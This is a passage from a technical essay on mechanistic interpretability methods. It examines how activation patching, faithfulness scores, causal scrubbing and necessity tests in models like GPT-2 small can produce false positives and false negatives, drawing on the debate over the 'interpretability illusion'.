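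To check for the illusion, they used what we can call the *row-space test*. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units, but a matrix, W_out, compresses their activations into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions are the *null space* of W_out, and the dimensions at right angles to them are its *row space*. Any direction splits into a null-space part and a row-space part, and the test discards the null-space part before patching. If the model uses the direction, the patch should have nearly the same effect as before, since the discarded part cannot affect the output. If the patch depended on the null-space part to make the projections differ, most of the effect should disappear.

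Every dimension of the residual stream affects at least one later component, so they selected the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads use to compute their attention and treated the rest as the null space.

| What they patched | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole MLP layer** | −8% | 0.0% |
| **MLP direction found by DAS** | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
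| **Whole residual stream** | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| **Residual-stream direction found by DAS** | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's null-space part, which cannot influence anything by itself, was removed. The residual-stream direction kept about nine tenths of its effect under the same test.

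Other measurements support this reading. On unpatched sentences, the null-space part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part. The MLP's output normally differed little between the two orders, but after the patch it differed strongly, with the sign reversed. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution to the residual-stream direction depended on the order of the names.

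Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP layer with random weights. They scaled its output to match the real layer's, ran DAS on its hidden units, and added the change produced by the patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original MLP direction had. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about IOI, so the patch worked because the layer sits between two groups of heads that communicate, not because of what the layer computes.

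The problem also occurs with larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave an FLDD of 62%, but separating the null-space and row-space parts and patching them as independent directions reduced this to 17%. The same operation on a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream left the effect intact, with an FLDD of 190% before and 200% after.

They expect the illusion to be common. Whenever an earlier component passes a signal to a later one through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between can read the signal, so their hidden units usually contain a direction that tracks it. W_out can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, so some combination of hidden units would imitate the signal if that combination were active. Combining these two directions gives one that passes a patching test, even though the layer plays no part in the task. If this is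 right, a researcher who searches every layer with DAS should expect several false positives for each real signal. But the argument holds only if such layers are inactive, and the paper demonstrates the illusion in only two settings.

### Successful edits to facts

The second setting is factual recall. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model should answer "Paris". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method developed by Meng and colleagues, can make it answer "Rome" by changing one MLP layer's output matrix from W_out to W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This *rank-1 edit* adds a multiple of a to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on how strongly the hidden activations point along b. Hase and colleagues had found, puzzlingly, that these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

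Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that a patch along one direction can be rewritten as a rank-1 edit. Let u_A be the hidden activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt and u_B those for a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from B into A along v changes the layer's output by

((u_B − u_A) · v) W_out v

If a equals this vector and b is any vector for which b · u_A = 1, the edit makes exactly the same change to the layer's output at that token as the patch does. So if a layer contains an illusory patch for a fact, there is also an edit to that layer that changes the fact, whether or not the fact is stored there.

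The connection also holds approximately in reverse. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, an intervention on one direction closely imitated ROME's edits. Without its null-space part, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

An edit is supposed to change the model, so activating a dormant pathway is an acceptable way for it to work. The false positive is concluding that a layer stores a fact because editing that layer changes the model's answer.

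### The reply and the toy network

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Geiger also co-authored the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which contains the same table of results. The two papers agree on most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The papers disagree about whether the row-space test is sound and whether the MLP direction was ever a positive result.

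Their first argument is that the test rejects good directions. They apply it to unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the correct answer. The row space of the output weights is the line through (0, 2, 1), and unit 3's component along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The good direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

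The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula uses v twice, once to measure the difference and once to apply it, so a vector shorter than 1 weakens the patch twice. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the row-space part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling that part to length 1. The calculation is easy to repeat with and without rescaling, both for this vector and for the illusory direction.

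| Output after patching from 5 into 1 | Whole direction | Row-space part, unscaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 3 (good)** | 5 | 1.8 (keeps 20%) | 5 (keeps 100%) |
| **Sum of units 1 and 2 (illusory)** | 5 | 2.6 (keeps 40%) | 5 (keeps 100%) |

Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the good one. With rescaling, both keep their full effect, because the row space is a single line and both row-space parts become the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The good direction therefore no longer looks illusory, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make it look even more so because its two parts are shorter than 1. So the counterexample doesn't work against the test as Makelov and colleagues define it. But the toy network doesn't support the test either, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled version.

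The test does separate the two directions if we treat units 1 and 2 as an MLP layer and unit 3 as the residual connection around it. The MLP's row space is then unit 2 alone. Unit 2 is 0 on every input, so patching the row-space part has no effect, and the test correctly rejects the illusory direction. Patching the whole MLP also has no effect, as in GPT-2 small. Unit 3 has no null space, so it keeps 100% of its effect.

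This defense assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. Makelov and colleagues show that if all three hidden units are rotated together, the "illusory" direction can take over the role of unit 3, and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues make the same point by noting that the network can be read as computing x − x + x, so the signal can be said to travel through either the first x or the last.

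So the toy network can't be used to decide whether the test is reliable, and the evidence has to come from GPT-2 small. There the score dropped from 46.7% to 13.5% with the row-space part rescaled, so the drop isn't a result of using a short vector. Before rescaling, that part had a length of about 0.75. Without rescaling, the change in the layer's output would have been multiplied by 0.75², or 0.56, and the score would have been roughly 8%.

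### Null-space variation and the choice of score

Wu and colleagues also argue that it is normal for a network's activations to vary in the null space. Different inputs produce different activations within some region, and there is no reason for that region to be orthogonal to the directions the next layer ignores. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a null-space component.

This is a good objection to a rule that forbids null-space parts, but the row-space test only checks whether the effect survives without them. The residual-stream direction passes even though it has a null-space part of length 0.41, measured against what the name movers read. A harder objection is that the MLP might contain two real position signals that cancel, as in x − x + x. Patching the whole layer would change both signals and show no effect, while patching only one would show an effect. Makelov and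 colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. They consider it unlikely because strong signals rarely cancel almost exactly, because the effect also appears with random weights, and because it would imply that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components takes part in the task. I think the random weights are the best of these reasons, since training could not have produced a cancellation in an untrained layer.

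Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing about the score. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that does the task correctly about 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. In their earlier work on Alpaca, a larger language model, DAS reached an IIA of around 85%. The MLP direction would fail any reasonable pass mark for IIA, so there would be no false positive to explain.

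They add that FLDD can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% although the behaviour has hardly changed. This applies when a model gives the two names almost equal probabilities, but GPT-2 small's average logit difference in the test sentences is about 3.3, which means odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The patch considerably lowers the odds of the right name, though it rarely changes the answer.

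Requiring a high IIA protects against the illusory direction here, but it also produces more false negatives for components that share a task, as the reply's own experiments show. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately and got an IIA of 0% every time, even though two of these heads are S-inhibition heads. The IIA was below 20% for those two heads together and 48% for the layer's full attention output. A high threshold for single heads would therefore have rejected real parts of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD for this reason, since four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading, so one component often cannot flip the answer alone.

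The reply also criticises the experiments on factual recall, and here I think it is largely right. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need only encode "return the other prompt's answer", and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. The experiments still show that a successful patch doesn't locate a fact, but they are weak evidence about how often DAS would mislead someone who trained it on many examples and tested it on new ones. IOI is therefore the only case in their paper that meets the reply's standards for training and testing.

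### Activations that real inputs never produce

Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, later worked with Grant, Han and colleagues on *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). They ask how often patching produces *divergent* activations, meaning ones that no real input would produce, and when this matters. The illusion is a special case of divergence, because moving a dormant direction always produces a value outside its normal range.

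They prove that some divergence is almost unavoidable when one patches individual coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on zero, which includes the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. More generally, every swap stays inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Some swaps must therefore leave any other convex region, but the proof doesn't establish how many do or whether the model behaves differently when they do.

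Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations. In language models, all three produced activations measurably further from natural activations than a comparable natural sample was.

Divergence that later layers ignore is harmless for many purposes, but divergence that activates a hidden pathway is *pernicious*. In the toy network, the illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1), which diverges in both ways. The patch breaks the match between units 1 and 3 that holds on every real input, but nothing downstream uses unit 1. The value of 2 in unit 2 is pernicious because it alone moves the output from 1 to 5.

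Grant and colleagues build a small network in which the same thing happens without DAS. It assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of class B moves it into class A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit. They also show that a hidden pathway can go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, even though the second context alone would not produce class C.

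They add a term to the DAS training objective, the *counterfactual latent loss*, which penalises a patched activation for being far from the average of natural activations with the intended state. If the patch is supposed to produce a state in which the repeated name comes first, for example, the average can come from sentences where it does. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, a version of the loss cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while the IIA stayed above 99%. Directions trained with it also worked better on classes left out of training.

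The loss reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. Even a small patch can activate a hidden pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole state would, so a check on the size of the change can miss the problem.

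Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The illusory direction in the toy network is good evidence for an effect claim, such as "patching this direction makes the network output 5", but misleading evidence for a use claim. Somebody who only wants to steer the model may not care which pathway produces the effect. Even divergence in a null space can matter if the claim concerns the individual steps of a calculation whose total stays the same. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful, and they doubt that one list could serve every claim. Much of the earlier dispute also depends on which claim is being tested. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of the illusion as an interesting discovery about the model's latent causal structure, but it could still be a false positive for a claim about normal operation.

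### Extra evidence and the errors it reduces

Patching the whole component is an easy check against false positives. In GPT-2 small, it casts doubt on the MLP direction, whose effect is much larger than that of the layer containing it and has the opposite sign. But rejecting every direction that outperforms its component would be too strict. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the validated residual-stream direction also outperforms its component, with an FLDD of 140.7% against the component's 123.6%. The rule would also reject a real signal that another part of the same component cancels. A large mismatch is a reason to investigate further, and a small one is weak evidence either way.

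Measuring how much the activations spread along each part of a direction also reduces false positives. If the part that can reach the output barely varies on real inputs, the model is probably not using it to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues object that such measurements are only correlations, and cite neurons that track a concept closely but have little effect on the output. Their objection is strongest when researchers use a wide spread to accept a direction. A narrow spread is better evidence against a direction than a wide spread is for one, though it can still produce a false negative if later layers amplify small differences. The row-space test complements this measurement because it intervenes on the model, but it needs a null space that researchers can identify. In the residual stream, they have to choose a substitute.

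Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token has to pass through it. A signal therefore can't bypass a patch there, as it can bypass one in the MLP. This lowers the risk of false positives but gives a less specific answer, because finding a signal in the residual stream doesn't identify the component that wrote it.

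Another option is to stop selecting directions by their patching effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activations into subspaces that share as little information as possible, and patches them only afterwards. In the toy network, the illusory direction fails this criterion because x can be recovered both from it and from the rest of the activation. Unit 3 also fails, because unit 1 duplicates it. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 passes because the activations vary only along it, and patching along it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), a natural activation. The criterion avoids the false positive, but it cannot identify unit 3 as the unit the output depends on.

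Tracing the mechanism before and after the patched location can reduce both false positives and false negatives. It counts against the MLP direction, because the MLP layer doesn't normally write the position signal that the patch makes it write. It supports the residual-stream direction, because the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read from it. It can also show that a component matters even if it contributes too little to flip the answer by itself, such as a single S-inhibition head with an IIA of 0%. But this evidence requires a circuit that somebody has already worked out. In IOI, that circuit came from earlier patching and ablation. Ablation, like patching, can give later components inputs that they would never normally receive, so the errors of the two methods may not be independent.

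## Faithfulness scores and the wrong circuits they accept

Unlike a patch, which tests one part of a model, a faithfulness score tests a whole circuit. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how closely the output matches the full model's. Researchers use the score to decide whether to accept a circuit, and search programs use it to choose which circuit to return. But the score also depends on the ablation method, and a worse circuit sometimes scores higher than a better one.

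### Logit difference and KL divergence

Wang and colleagues scored their IOI circuit by the share of the logit difference that it recovers:

logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

Above 100%, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. Below 0%, it favours the wrong name.

The main alternative compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the full model gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

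KL = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

summed over all tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they separate, so researchers average it over many prompts and put a minus sign in front to get a faithfulness score. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, rescales it to f = 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. A perfect circuit then scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

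Logit difference and KL divergence can give conflicting results. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 2%, while the circuit gives them 30% and 1% and spreads the rest over other tokens in the model's proportions. Both make "Mary" 30 times as likely as "John", so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But the KL divergence is about 0.2, because the circuit has moved 31% of the probability to other tokens. It would be a mistake to accept this circuit as an explanation of the whole prediction, or to reject it if it is only supposed to explain the choice between the two names.

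### The ablation behind the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Experimenters have to choose at least the following:

- **The replacement value.** It can be zero, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt, which is known as *resampling*.
- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them.
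- **Token positions.** A circuit may claim that a head matters only at certain words. The experimenter can then ablate that head at all the other words or leave it intact throughout.
- **Prompts.** Both the test sentences and the sentences that supply the replacement values affect the result.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, replacing their activations with means, and got a faithfulness score of 87%. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead. With edge ablation and the specified token positions, which matches the original claim most closely, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of means or ablated at every token position, and some combinations scored below 0%. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means, and was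 higher when the repeated name came first.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method hides the circuit's error of 1 on each sentence, and the second lets the sentence with the smaller model difference dominate. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

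Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros destroys information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next, while replacing them with means or resampled values mostly preserves it. A circuit that includes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next therefore needs to be tested with zeros, and one that only explains which name it will be needs to be tested with means or resampling.

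They demonstrate this on the compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which do not vary between inputs. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the circuit works without the connection, but replacing the values with zeros destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had graded three search programs that used resampling against a reference circuit that was correct for zeros, so the programs were penalized for omitting connections that make no difference under resampling. All three programs perfectly recovered a reference circuit suited to resampling, both on this model and on the one that reverses a list.

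Resampling can also add misleading information. When a model was asked which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model left about 33% of the answers correct, as random guessing would. Resampling left none correct, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that athlete's sport.

### Different inputs and extra connections

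*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the effect of changing only the inputs. The task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should answer "D". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data. On each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

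The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Concluding from this that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms would probably be a false positive. Edges found only in one band's circuit also improved accuracy on the other bands, and in every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. The test could have missed a small specialisation, since it had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. But the same tests detected separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

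The paper also compares two ways of scoring a circuit. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections the search program selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If a circuit includes one of a head's hundred outgoing connections, source-level scoring keeps all hundred, so it tests a much larger circuit than the one proposed. Source-level scoring raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim about particular connections can therefore pass a source-level test even when those connections are far from sufficient. If the claim is only that certain heads matter, however, edge-level scoring may reject it for omitting connections the claim didn't rule out.

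### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score also doesn't test what the parts of a circuit compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends ablation to hypotheses that assign a role to each part. In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable's value and check whether the model gives the new answer that the hypothesis predicts. In causal scrubbing, they keep each variable's value fixed and change everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

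Suppose the hypothesis concerns a network that takes three numbers. Part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and a later part combines the two results. Part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), this implies the following:

1. The activation of A can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
2. The activation of B can come from any input whose second number is above 3.
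3. The activation of C can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every such replacement at once, choosing at random among the permitted inputs. Each path can get a different input, and in one of Redwood Research's experiments a single run combined up to 51 inputs. The experimenter then compares the average loss, a measure of the model's error, with the original loss. A score of 100% means the loss is unchanged, and 0% means it is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled.

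The replacements come from real inputs because the usual hypothesis is that an activation carries no relevant information, which is a weaker claim than that the model would work without it. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives the example of a model that normally depends on modules 1 and 2 but has learned to switch to module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2 to zero barely affects performance, which wrongly supports the hypothesis that the module is irrelevant. Resampling keeps module 2 active but gives it the wrong information, so performance falls.

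Redwood Research tested a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Two hypotheses about parts of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the combined hypothesis recovered 72%. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a simple account of its induction heads recovered only 35%. Letting information flow along additional paths raised the figure to 86%.

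If a hypothesis is exactly right, none of the permitted replacements should affect the loss, so a clear rise in the loss shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong. But an unchanged loss doesn't show that the hypothesis is right, as Redwood Research acknowledges. If two features always occur together in the data, a hypothesis that mistakes one for the other permits exactly the same replacements as the correct one. The loss may also stay the same when a hypothesis leaves out parts whose effects cancel.

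Two errors in a proposed IOI circuit can cancel. Suppose the heads that favour the right name add 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The numbers are invented, but both kinds of head are real. A circuit that omits the negative name movers, along with helpful heads worth 1.5, also produces 3.5 and scores 100%. Checking each sentence separately wouldn't expose the problem if the two omissions cancel in every sentence. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific. The adversary could add the negative name movers, which would lower the score to 2 / 3.5, or 57%, and reveal that other heads are missing.

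Rejections are hard to interpret for a different reason. Taken literally, causal scrubbing rejects any explanation that scores below 100%, including one that is right except for one minor path. In practice the researchers accepted lower scores, which they call an inconsistency in their approach. One of them later commented on the post that he didn't know what the numbers meant, although a score of 95% would have inclined him to believe an explanation. Without an agreed passing score, the method has no definite rate of false positives or false negatives.

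### Ranking circuits of equal size

Researchers who only want the best of several circuits don't need to choose a pass mark. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well faithfulness scores identify the best circuit, using four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (the task with the years), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters).

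They made alternatives to each published circuit by replacing some of its parts with the same number from outside it. The replacements ranged from one part to 75% of the circuit, and they made 30 random versions at each distinct size. Both circuits in each comparison were the same size, so neither could score higher by keeping more of the model.

Each circuit received two scores. F is the KL faithfulness score on 100 validation prompts, under whichever ablation the experimenters were testing. Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, always with resampling. (For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that are later than the starting year.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, the score *misranks* the pair when

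Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The first four columns of numbers below give the share of pairs misranked in each task. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all pairs in which choosing by F would have lowered Q by at least five percentage points.

| Ablation used for F | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym | Loss of 5+ points, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
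| **Resampling** | 6.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| **Mean** | 24.7% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| **Zero** | 19.5% | 53.4% | 18.6% | 33.8% | 21.0% |

With resampling, the score usually ranks the better circuit higher. When it didn't, the median loss was one percentage point, which on IOI is three answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three replacements each). Some of these misrankings could disappear with a different set of prompts. The result for Greater-Than with zeros is much worse. Choosing at random would have misranked about half of the pairs, and the score's misrankings lost 25.5 points on average.

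Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four search programs had returned: ACDC, two forms of edge attribution patching (EAP and EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. Under resampling, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. These rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, probably because the programs return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. But the losses are no larger. The median was 0.67 points, and again only about 0.7% of pairs lost five points or more.

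### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to *context distortion*. The parts inside a circuit normally take input from parts outside it. When the experimenter replaces those inputs, the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model. One circuit may perform better under these conditions than another for reasons unrelated to how well it explains the model.

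To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the search programs' output that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a gap in Q of at least half a point. Without changing either circuit, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model and recomputed F. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted a success only if a set that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts also corrected it on the test prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring roughly 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

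The experiment shows that replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. Two circuits can be ranked in only two orders, so 50 attempts to disturb the ranking give many chances to reverse it. Using new prompts guards against a reversal that depends on particular sentences, but a change could favour B for an irrelevant reason on both sets of prompts. The experiment lacks a control that applies the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs and counts how many become wrong. Geng and colleagues also ran no matched random controls, and they warn that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

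### Resampling as the standard

The larger problem is how "better circuit" is defined. Q also comes from running a circuit with the rest of the model ablated, so it is a second faithfulness score and doesn't identify the true mechanism. In the resampling row of the table, F and Q use the same ablation and differ only in their prompts and how they compare outputs. The top answer can change after a tiny shift in probability and stay the same after a large one, so some misrankings are disagreements between two reasonable measures.

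The other rows compare means or zeros against a standard based on resampling, which gives resampling an advantage. If Q had used zeros, the zero row would probably score better and the resampling row worse. The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore measures how often zeros disagree with resampling. It is an error rate only if resampling is the right test, and Redwood Research's arguments give some reason to prefer resampling.

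Q does detect damage. On IOI, it fell from 99% for the published circuit to 48% for circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced. But neither a high Q nor a low one is enough to tell whether a circuit has the right mechanism. The published Docstring circuit had a Q of only 34%, and three of the four search programs found circuits that scored higher on average. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a failure to rank by behaviour.

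The other half of the study uses ten InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. With resampling, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the model. When one circuit in the pair was the known one, it misranked 50 of 1,769 pairs (2.8%), and none of those errors lost as much as five points. With zeros instead of resampling, it misranked 30.5%, and in one model 71.7%, with an average loss of 61 points. These are the clearest false positives in the study, since the higher-scoring circuits differ from the known mechanism and reproduce much less of the model's behaviour.

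Even here, Geng and colleagues used Q to decide which circuit was better. If an edited circuit beat the known one on both F and Q, they counted the ranking as correct. If the known circuit scored better on F but the edited one scored better on Q, they counted a misranking. The rates therefore don't measure how often the score ranks a wrong mechanism higher. The known circuits are also larger than designed, because the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component to reproduce how InterpBench runs them. One circuit grew from 30 connections to 587. Swapping one of the extra connections may not make the explanation worse.

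### One score, two errors

Raising the pass mark for a faithfulness score normally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. But if the worse of two circuits scores higher, no pass mark can accept the better one and reject the worse one. Suppose the better circuit scores 0.90 and the worse one 0.93. A pass mark of 0.95 rejects both, and 0.85 accepts both. A pass mark between the two scores rejects the better circuit, a false negative, and accepts the worse one, a false positive. Choosing the circuit with the higher score causes the same two errors.

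A search makes it more likely that a wrong circuit will score highest, because the best circuit has to outscore every rival. If 29 rivals each had an independent 5% chance of outscoring it, at least one would do so 77% of the time. Real circuits share parts and prompts, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above the chance for a single rival. Khadka uses reinforcement learning to train a search program that removes edges from GPT-2 small while keeping KL faithfulness high. Because the program may learn to exploit flaws in the score, Khadka adds separate checks, including whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit and whether random circuits of the same size do as well.

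Another safeguard is to choose a circuit only when several scores agree. Geng and colleagues also ranked the edited circuits by logit difference and by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. Their counts for the four language-model tasks, pooled over the three ablations, allow a comparison of the two rules.

| Rule | Chooses the better circuit | Chooses the worse circuit | Tie or no agreement |
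|---|---|---|---|
| **KL alone** | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| **All three measures must agree** | 50% | 4% | 46% |

Requiring all three measures to agree removes most of the wrong choices, but also about a third of the right ones. In 2,378 of the 151,605 comparisons, all three still favoured a circuit that was at least five points worse.

Requiring several ablations to agree can discard more correct choices than wrong ones. On Greater-Than, resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits and zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In at least 49% of pairs, then, zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher and resampling did not. A rule that required both to agree would choose neither circuit in those pairs, and it could eliminate at most the 4.4% of choices that resampling got wrong. A similar trade-off arises when a circuit must reach a pass mark under every ablation. If three ablations each wrongly reject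 10% of correct circuits, requiring a circuit to pass all three gives a false negative rate of between 10% and 30%. The false positive rate cannot exceed the lowest rate among the three tests, but it may not fall much below that if all three ablations distort the circuit's inputs in similar ways.

Agreement between ablation methods is most useful when they all test the same claim. If a circuit is only meant to explain how the model chooses between two names, rejecting it because it fails under zero ablation would be a false negative.

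## Necessity, completeness and minimality tests, and the real parts they reject

A faithfulness test keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. A *necessity test* ablates only the part that supposedly carries out a task, then checks whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the part fails. Most search programs apply some version of this test to every connection in a model. The test can reject real parts because models often have more than one way to do the same thing.

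### The argument for the necessity test

A rejection rests on three premises:

1. If the model uses a part for a task, it would do the task worse without that part.
2. Ablating the part shows what the model would do without it.
3. The score and the test sentences would reveal any real decline.

If all three premises hold and the score stays the same, the model doesn't use the part. The choice of ablation can undermine the second premise, and the choice of score and sentences can undermine the third. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, questions the first. He traces it to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In that theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Lewis noted that such dependence is enough for causation but not required for it.

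Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by the first premise neither rock did anything. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In a related case, *preemption*, the second cause acts only if the first one fails.

A network can contain both redundant paths and backup paths. Suppose paths A and B feed a unit that outputs the sum of their signals, up to a maximum of 4. In one version of the network, A and B both send 4. In the other, A sends 4, and B sends 4 only when A is missing.

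| Output after ablation | Both paths active | B is a silent backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing removed** | 4 | 4 |
| **A removed** | 4 | 4 |
| **B removed** | 4 | 4 |
| **Both removed** | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two paths looks unnecessary when tested alone, although together they produce the whole output. A program that tests them in turn will delete the first and keep the second, so the order of testing decides which half of the mechanism it returns.

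The two networks give identical results, but rejecting B can be a mistake in one and correct in the other. When both paths are active, rejecting either is a false negative. When B is a silent backup, rejecting A is still a false negative, but B does nothing on normal inputs, so rejecting it is a mistake only if the explanation also covers what the model does when damaged.

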